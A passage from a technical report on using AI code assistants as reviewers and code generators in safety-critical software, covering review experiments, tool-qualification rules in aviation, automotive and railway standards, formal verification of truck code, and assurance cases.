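The drop from one to zero happened because GPT-5.6 Sol reversed its verdict on an unchanged package when reviewing it again, not because removing a check improved the others. The reviewer also caught every defect that the missing scan or tests would have stopped, so in this experiment those checks added speed and consistency but didn't stop any additional defects. The reviewer was indispensable because many defects came with tests that didn't expose them. The automatic checks stopped all four wrong results that a test exposed but none of the 15 that the tests missed, all of which the reviewer stopped.

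The catch rate may overstate the reviewing model's ability. Zhou copied 11 of the defects from objections the model had raised during earlier work, so they were the kind a model could notice. The planted defects also didn't come from the author model misunderstanding its task, as GPT-5.5 did with the workpiece sensor in PLCWorld. The experiment therefore can't show whether a reviewing model from another company avoids the author model's blind spots, which was the reason for choosing one.

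### Using models from different companies

*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) offers the most direct support for mixing models. One software team had two to four models review the same code separately, and a person then checked which findings were real. Across 18 reviews, the team confirmed 154 defects, 56.5% of which were reported by only one model. On average, models from one company covered 33.6% of the defects, and models from two companies covered 57.1%.

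That gain is partly an artefact, because most of the companies' models reviewed only some of the code and the 33.6% counts every defect in unreviewed code as a miss. The models found about 51% of the defects in the code they reviewed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (both 2026), which between them covered all of the code, found 59%. Almost all the confirmed defects are ones that at least one model reported, so the count largely leaves out defects that every model missed. A Claude model helped draft the list of confirmed defects, and other Claude models were among the reviewers.

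Stone's data also can't show how much of the benefit came from using a different model and how much from trying again, because the team never ran the same model twice on the same code. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in a comparison of two model families, each of which found things the other didn't.

Running a model more than once can find many more bugs. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 20 open-source projects containing 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed. A single run of Muse Spark 1.3 (2026) found 15.9% of the bugs on average, and five runs together found 26.7%. The best single run by any model, from GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), found 20.8%.

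More runs and more models help little with bugs that are hard for models to find. Other models found 87% of the bugs that GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) found in all nine of its runs, but only 5% of those it never found. If the models' successes had been unrelated within each type of bug, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%. Some of the overlap comes from errors in the reference set, since Paina and colleagues rejected 12 of the 100 bugs they checked by hand, and a model is unlikely to find a listed bug that isn't real. But errors on that scale can't account for most of the bugs that every run missed.

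Majority voting among generated programs helps more when the programs come from different models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twelve models on 224 programming problems, counting only programs that had passed a few basic tests. Groups of three programs from a single model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% for groups from different models. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where a critical system most needs its backup to work.

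No combination of models beat the best single model, GPT-OSS 120B (2025), whose programs were right 98% of the time. The best mixed pair reached 97%. Most of the models were small or old, and the tasks were contest problems, so the exact figures may not hold for current agents. A company with a limited budget should probably choose the strongest reviewer it can find before adding a weaker one for variety. It can then compare a second run of that reviewer with a run of another company's model, counting only the real defects that the first run missed.

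## What safety standards require of an assistant and its output

Makers of critical software usually have to convince an outside assessor that their product meets a safety standard. The main standards have long had rules for tools such as compilers and test programs, and those rules also cover code assistants, though they were not written with assistants in mind. A company can qualify the tool by gathering the evidence the standard requires before anyone relies on its output without fully checking it. Otherwise, the company must check the output by other means.

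### Aircraft: DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C, the usual standard for software on civil aircraft, grades software from Level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, down to Level E, whose failure has no effect on safety. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. According to *DO-330 Introduction*, a guide from the avionics consultancy AFuzion, most tools take over part of a step and can insert or overlook an error, so in practice the need for qualification depends on whether anyone verifies the output.

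The amount of evidence depends on the software's level and on which of three criteria the tool meets:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. Code generators meet this criterion.
2. The tool automates a verification step and could miss an error, and the company also uses its results to justify skipping or reducing some other step.
3. The tool could miss an error, but it replaces only the step that it automates. Most verification tools belong here, according to the test-tool maker Rapita Systems.

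The criterion and the software level together give a tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (the most demanding) to TQL-5:

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion document, DO-330, lists what each level requires. At TQL-1, developing the tool requires about as much rigour as developing Level A software. At TQL-5, the company mainly has to write down what the tool must do in its own project and show that the tool does it, without evidence of how the supplier built it. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document* explains that other industries can also adopt DO-330, provided they set their own criteria.

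### Cars: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 rates hazards in road vehicles by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. The rating determines an integrity level, from ASIL A to ASIL D. Part 8 of the standard sets out two questions about each software tool.

ISO 26262 bases a tool's confidence level (TCL) on two factors. The first is tool impact, which is whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. If it couldn't, the tool gets the lowest level, TCL1. If it could, the level depends on the second factor, which is confidence that the rest of the process will prevent or catch the tool's error. High confidence also gives TCL1, medium confidence gives TCL2, and anything less gives TCL3. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* lists qualification as necessary for every level except TCL1.

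TCL1 can sound like a seal of approval, but it usually means that the company checks everything the tool produces. Validas' *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* points out that this checking can cost more than qualifying the tool. (Validas sells tool qualification.)

ISO 26262 lists four ways to qualify a tool: evidence from earlier use, assessment of the supplier's development process, validation of the tool, and development under a safety standard. For a TCL3 tool on an ASIL D function, it highly recommends the last two.

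### Plants and railways: IEC 61508 and EN 50716

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, including those in chemical plants. It sorts development tools into three classes by what their errors could do. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can contribute to the running code. T2 tools support testing or verification, so they can miss a defect but can't create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that directly or indirectly becomes part of the running code.

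Part 3 of the standard requires documentation that clearly defines how each T2 or T3 tool behaves, and an assessment of how much the company relies on the tool. For a T3 tool, the company also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification. Without that evidence, it must have effective measures to control the failures that the tool's faults could cause. The company therefore has to either qualify the tool or check its output again. EN 50716, the European railway software standard that replaced EN 50128, uses the same three classes.

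### Why the standards do not ask for a defect rate

These standards specify the work developers must do and the evidence they must keep. A company can't comply just by showing that its software has few defects. Hardware parts wear out at rates engineers can measure, but software defects are present from the start, and testing can't demonstrate the lowest failure rates before a product enters service. DO-178C therefore has 71 objectives for Level A software and 26 for Level D. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 20-115D* (2017) describes this kind of guidance as objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence. IEC 61508 does set target failure rates for complete safety functions, but for software it recommends development techniques at each integrity level.

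DO-178C sets no limit on defect density, so two projects can meet the same objectives with quite different numbers of defects. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) compares two similar aerospace projects. The one that used short development cycles had less than half the defect density of the traditional one.

The weakness of this approach is that there is little public data on how much any one objective reduces failures. An assessor who accepts the evidence has good reasons for confidence in the software but cannot quantify that confidence.

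A reviewing assistant's 95% recall is therefore unfamiliar evidence under these standards, which don't require recall figures for human reviewers either. They control human review indirectly, by requiring plans, records and, for many Level A objectives, a reviewer other than the author. ISO 26262 likewise requires evidence for each software component, from its safety requirements to its unit and integration tests, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes. Developers would still have to do most of that work even if the assistant had excellent recall.

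The FAA treats DO-178C as an acceptable way to show compliance, but not the only one, so a manufacturer could propose a case based partly on measured recall. The manufacturer would then have to persuade the regulator without an established method to cite.

### One assistant in three jobs

Suppose a carmaker uses an assistant on an ASIL D brake controller. Until now, human reviewers have found 70 of every 100 defects, and later tests have caught 80% of the remaining 30, so six defects get through. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

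The carmaker could use the assistant as an extra reviewer and keep all its existing checks. If the assistant misses a defect, the carmaker is no worse off than before, so it can classify the assistant as TCL1. If the assistant finds half of the 30 defects that the human reviewers missed, 15 reach the tests and three get through. Higher recall makes the assistant more useful but isn't needed for the safety argument. That argument requires the human reviewers to stay as careful as before, which tool classification doesn't cover. If they came to rely on the assistant and found only 40 defects, and the assistant found half of the other 60, six would get through, the same number as without the assistant.

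If the assistant replaces the human reviewers, it becomes TCL2 or TCL3, depending on how likely the later tests are to catch the defects it misses. If it finds 80 of the 100 defects instead of the reviewers' 70, and the tests still catch 80% of the rest, four get through instead of six. But the assistant may miss subtler defects than people do, and if the tests catch only 60% of those, eight get through. The carmaker therefore needs to know both the assistant's recall on the carmaker's own code and which defects the assistant misses.

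When the assistant generates code, it introduces errors instead of looking for them. Suppose the brake controller has 2,000 required elements and the assistant has 95% recall, so it omits 100. If reviewers and tests catch these omissions as well as they caught human mistakes, six get through. But reviewers may be less likely to notice a gap in fluent, plausible code, and the assistant may have written the tests from the same misreading of a requirement. If reviewers catch 50% of the omissions and tests catch 40% of the rest, 30 get through. At the same catch rates, 12 would still get through if the assistant had 98% recall.

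For a code generator, the most important recall figure is the share of its errors that later checks catch. In this example, the checks together catch 94% in the first case and 70% in the second. ISO 26262 likewise bases a generator's confidence level on how likely the process is to catch its errors, not on how often it makes them. To measure the checks' recall, the carmaker would need a sample of errors that the assistant really made. Planting typical human mistakes in the code instead could overstate the recall.

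The other standards treat the three jobs similarly:

| Job | ISO 26262 | DO-178C, Level A | IEC 61508 and EN 50716 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reviewer | TCL1 | No qualification | T2 |
| Replacement for human review | TCL2 or TCL3 | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the company also cuts other checks | T2 |
| Code generator, output fully checked | TCL1 | No qualification | T3, with measures to control its errors |
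| Code generator, output not fully checked | TCL2 or TCL3 | TQL-1 | T3, with evidence that it meets its specification |

The same model can need no qualification for one job and the most demanding kind for another, so a supplier can't truthfully call an assistant "qualified" without naming the job. An assessor might classify a particular case differently.

The assistant that AWS and AUMOVIO built shows one way to separate generation from checking. Zinovyeva and colleagues made its automotive rule checks available as a separate tool that developers can run on any code at any time. The company can then qualify this tool, which is smaller and more predictable than the model. However, the model uses the same checks while it writes, so its remaining errors will mostly be ones the checks can't detect.

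### Obstacles to qualifying a language model

Qualification compares a tool with a specification of what it should do. A coverage tool is simple to specify because it should report every line that the tests did not run. "Find the defects in this code" does not define a correct answer that way. This lack of a clear specification is the main obstacle even at TQL-5, which does not require anyone to explain how the model works internally. In the talk *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the embedded-software company Wind River, also asks whether anyone can estimate how many defects an AI tool will miss.

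A company could give the assistant a narrower job, such as reporting only the places where a program ignores an error code. It could then write a precise requirement for that job and test the assistant on hundreds of cases. But a conventional analyser, which gives the same result every time and is easier to qualify, can often do such a narrow job too.

Varying output is another obstacle. Charrier considers probabilistic results a poor fit for a process that expects predictable ones. A company can remove much of the variation by fixing the model's settings and hardware, but a repeatable answer can still be wrong. Small changes to the prompt or the code can also change the answer, as the UDisks developers found.

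Models also change faster than the products they help to build. Qualification applies to a particular version of a tool, so a new version means repeating at least some of the work. Qualification is hard even for conventional tools. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) lists compliance with safety standards among the open challenges for ESBMC, the model checker that SpecVerify uses, although it has been in development since 2009 and has won 43 competition awards. A company can keep using the same version of an open model by running it on its own computers, but it then keeps that model's weaknesses while newer models improve.

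If a language model generates aircraft code and nobody fully checks its output, the requirements also cover how the supplier made the model. FAS's *FTP1009 Rev 6*, an information paper on DO-330, explains that at TQL-1 to TQL-4, the tools used to develop or verify a tool must also be qualified if nobody verifies their output. For a language model, that could include the programs that filtered its training data. It is hard to see how any current model could meet this requirement.

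A company that uses two different models still has to consider tool qualification. The certification specialist Frédéric Pothon argues that using two dissimilar tools usually changes the development process rather than replacing qualification. The company has to assess each tool again in the new process, and may find that one or both need a lower level of qualification or none. It would also have to deal with mistakes that both models make.

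In June 2026 ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, held a workshop at which the working assumption was that companies should use AI but keep a human in the loop, and claim no credit for its output until the qualification standards catch up. That amounts to the extra-reviewer job. One speaker favoured tuning AI reviewers to miss as little as possible even if they raise more false alarms: "better an annoying alert than an invisible defect." (Another had to ask the audience to disregard a cost figure on a slide because an AI search tool had made it up.)

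In *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, Slotosch (2025) proposes having AI tools do the architecture, coding, testing and reviews for an ISO 26262 project. Conventional checks such as static analysis and code coverage would validate the tools' output, so people would seldom need to intervene. Slotosch describes the idea as mainly theoretical. Its weak point is probably that the tools could misread requirements, which those checks aren't designed to detect.

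### New standards for AI tools

The most relevant new standard is ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety and AI. It builds on technical report TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024). The British standards body BSI says the new document is needed because the existing general standards for functional safety don't comprehensively cover AI. Most of the discussion concerns AI inside a product, such as a car's vision system. But the scope of Part 1, as given in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, also includes using AI to design, develop and verify safety functions, which is how a code assistant would be used.

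TS 22440 was still a draft in mid-2026. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In June, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) also listed the standard as a draft and highlighted its Appendix C, which covers classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix could eventually settle some of the questions above, but it can still change, and companies can't yet base a certification on it.

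TR 5469 separates AI that makes decisions automatically during development, such as a code generator whose output goes into the product, from AI that only assists engineers, such as an extra reviewer. Validas describes the second kind as one level less critical.

Guidance for particular industries is at a similar stage:

- In aviation, ELISA's June slides gave the end of 2026 as the planned publication date for ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and American standard. It deals with aviation products that contain AI, so it may not help much with assistants. The European regulator, EASA, had a third issue of its AI concept paper out for comment.
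- In the car industry, VDA's *AI in QM* (2026), a quality-management guide from the German industry association, has a chapter on AI development tools. Companies first identify the risks in each development task, then evaluate the tool and work out what qualification it needs. In February 2026 ISO (2026) also listed a proposal for a new multi-part version of ISO/PAS 8800, its document on AI safety in road vehicles.
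- For nuclear power, the UK regulator commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which considers how regulation could safely allow AI in nuclear operations. It is a consultant's report, not a set of requirements.

Until the drafts become standards, companies have to follow the older rules when they use assistants. The easiest way to do that is to make the assistants' output checkable.

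### Proving truck code against a contract

A mathematical proof is the strongest check available for generated code, although it covers only the properties that someone has specified. Suppliers have begun to sell AI code generation and proof together. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, from November 2026, presents a product in which AI writes the code and a proof tool verifies it.

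In May 2026, Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues tried contract-based verification on two control modules from Scania trucks (*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*). One warns the driver when the steering fluid is low. The other blocks the gearbox valves when the engine might run too fast, which could be fatal. The researchers trust the specifications and the checking tools but not the code, whether a person or a model wrote it.

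Each main function has a contract, which states what the function may assume when it starts, what must be true when it ends and which memory it may change. The tool Frama-C then tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every permitted input. A function can pass and still do something it shouldn't, such as calling another module's functions. The team therefore added a second contract that lists the outside functions each module may call, and wrote a tool to check it. The code must also compile and pass a check against the MISRA C coding rules. All the programs compiled, with these results for the other checks:

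| Module and author | Proof | MISRA C | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox, Scania's engineers | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Gearbox, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), two versions | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Gearbox, GPT-4o (2024) | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Steering fluid, Scania's engineers | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Steering fluid, Claude Sonnet 4.6, two versions | Timed out | Failed | Passed |
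| Steering fluid, GPT-4o | Timed out | Failed | Passed |

Claude's gearbox code did better in these checks than the engineers' code, but that doesn't make it safer, because Amilon and colleagues believe the engineers' MISRA violations reflect Scania's adapted version of the rules. In the steering module, all the engineers' violations were in library files that the module includes.

The timeouts are harder to interpret because the generated code might be correct but hard to prove. Frama-C proved the engineers' steering code in about eight seconds but couldn't finish any of the generated versions in ten minutes. Claude's versions were about twice as long as the engineers' 88 lines, but GPT-4o's was slightly shorter than the engineers' code and also timed out. The table covers only six generated programs, which the researchers chose as representative, so it can't provide a success rate.

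The contracts took about two person-weeks per module. For those 88 lines of steering code, the researchers wrote 271 lines of specification. The written requirements were so poor that the researchers studied the engineers' code to resolve ambiguities. A new module would have no code to consult, and a contract based on existing code can inherit that code's mistakes.

Some of the team's own rules also remain unchecked. The interface tool can't yet verify that a module calls outside functions in the right order, for example setting up a shared variable before reading it. None of the checks covers timing, although the truck's scheduler runs each module every ten milliseconds.

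With this approach, the assistant needs no qualification, but the checking tools do if the company relies on them. A bug in the prover could let a defect through, just as a careless reviewer could. The advantage is that the prover has a precise specification and changes far less often than a language model.

### Checking railway data with written rules

Railways have used this kind of checking tool for years. The European Train Control System (ETCS) relies on data about the track, such as speed limits and the positions of balises, the beacons between the rails that send information to passing trains. In 2019 a French high-speed train running under ETCS went through points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h. Accident investigators then recommended that evaluations of ETCS data validation explicitly use testing and formal proof tools.

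*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a system from July 2026 at the French company CLEARSY. Engineers write rules about the track data in B, a language based on set theory and logic, and a solver checks the data against them. One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least five metres apart. The solver has a T2 certificate under EN 50128, so companies can use it to verify safety software up to the highest railway integrity level.

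Claude (version not stated) drafted the rules and helped write the programs that convert the data for the solver. Human reviewers must approve each draft. This division of work is riskier than Scania's, where people wrote the specifications. If Claude writes a rule that is too weak, the solver will apply it as written and pass bad data. Reviewers and tools caught some faulty drafts, including a rule about distances between balises that didn't match the official clause.

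Unwritten rules are the larger gap at present. Lecomte and Germain extracted 147 rules from the ETCS specifications:

| Rules | Number |
|---|---|
| Checkable from the track data and written | 22 |
| Checkable from the track data but not yet written | 21 |
| Not checkable from the track data | 104 |

The third group includes rules about how onboard equipment reacts and how balises encode their messages. The solver can therefore check about 15% of the catalogue. The team has also written 60 rules about data consistency that are not in the catalogue. A clean result shows only that the data breaks none of the rules that somebody has written.

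The team tested 42 rules on data with planted errors. Seven rules reported violations, each matching a planted error. Another 28 found nothing wrong, and the remaining seven had no relevant data to check. The solver sensibly reports this last group separately, because a rule with nothing to check hasn't verified anything. The paper doesn't state how many errors the team planted, so the test can't provide a recall figure. On realistic data, the team had run only three rules on one small example.

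Lecomte and Germain also describe a case in which the railway simulator rejected a well-formed scenario file that Claude had produced. They present this as evidence that the safeguards work, but the file lacked a checksum that the simulator expects, so the case provides little evidence that the safeguards would stop a dangerous speed limit. The human review results, which would be more informative, are due in a later paper.

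### A recall figure in an assurance case

Companies combine this kind of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Stroud (2026) traces the idea to the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform. After the inquiry, offshore operators had to submit safety cases, and most regulated sectors in the UK now use them.

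Suppose the carmaker wants to replace human review of its brake software with the assistant. It first runs the assistant silently for a year alongside the existing reviews. At the end it knows of 60 dangerous defects, of which the assistant found 57 and the human reviewers found 48. (These numbers are invented too.) The main claim in its assurance case is that the change will not increase the number of dangerous defects that reach vehicles. That claim needs at least five others:

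| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant found more of the known dangerous defects than the reviewers did | 57 of 60 (95%, with an interval of 86% to 99%) against 48 of 60 (80%) |
| The 60 defects are typical of those in future code | They come from every change made during the year, plus an expert audit of a random sample that both had passed |
| Developers will use the assistant that the company tested | Records of the model version, instructions and access to code, with a new trial after any change |
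| Later tests catch the assistant's misses at least as often as they caught the reviewers' misses | Test results for the defects that each missed |
| Developers deal correctly with the assistant's warnings | An independent check of the warnings they dismissed |

The recall figure supports only the first of these claims, but supports it fairly well. The assistant found 11 defects that the reviewers missed, and the reviewers found two that the assistant missed. If the two were equally good at finding defects, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

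The fourth claim is the weakest, because the assistant missed only three defects, too few to show much about how well the tests catch what it misses. The carmaker should look closely at the two that only the reviewers found. If both were timing faults in code that handles interrupts, the carmaker could keep human review for that code and limit the claim to the rest of the software.
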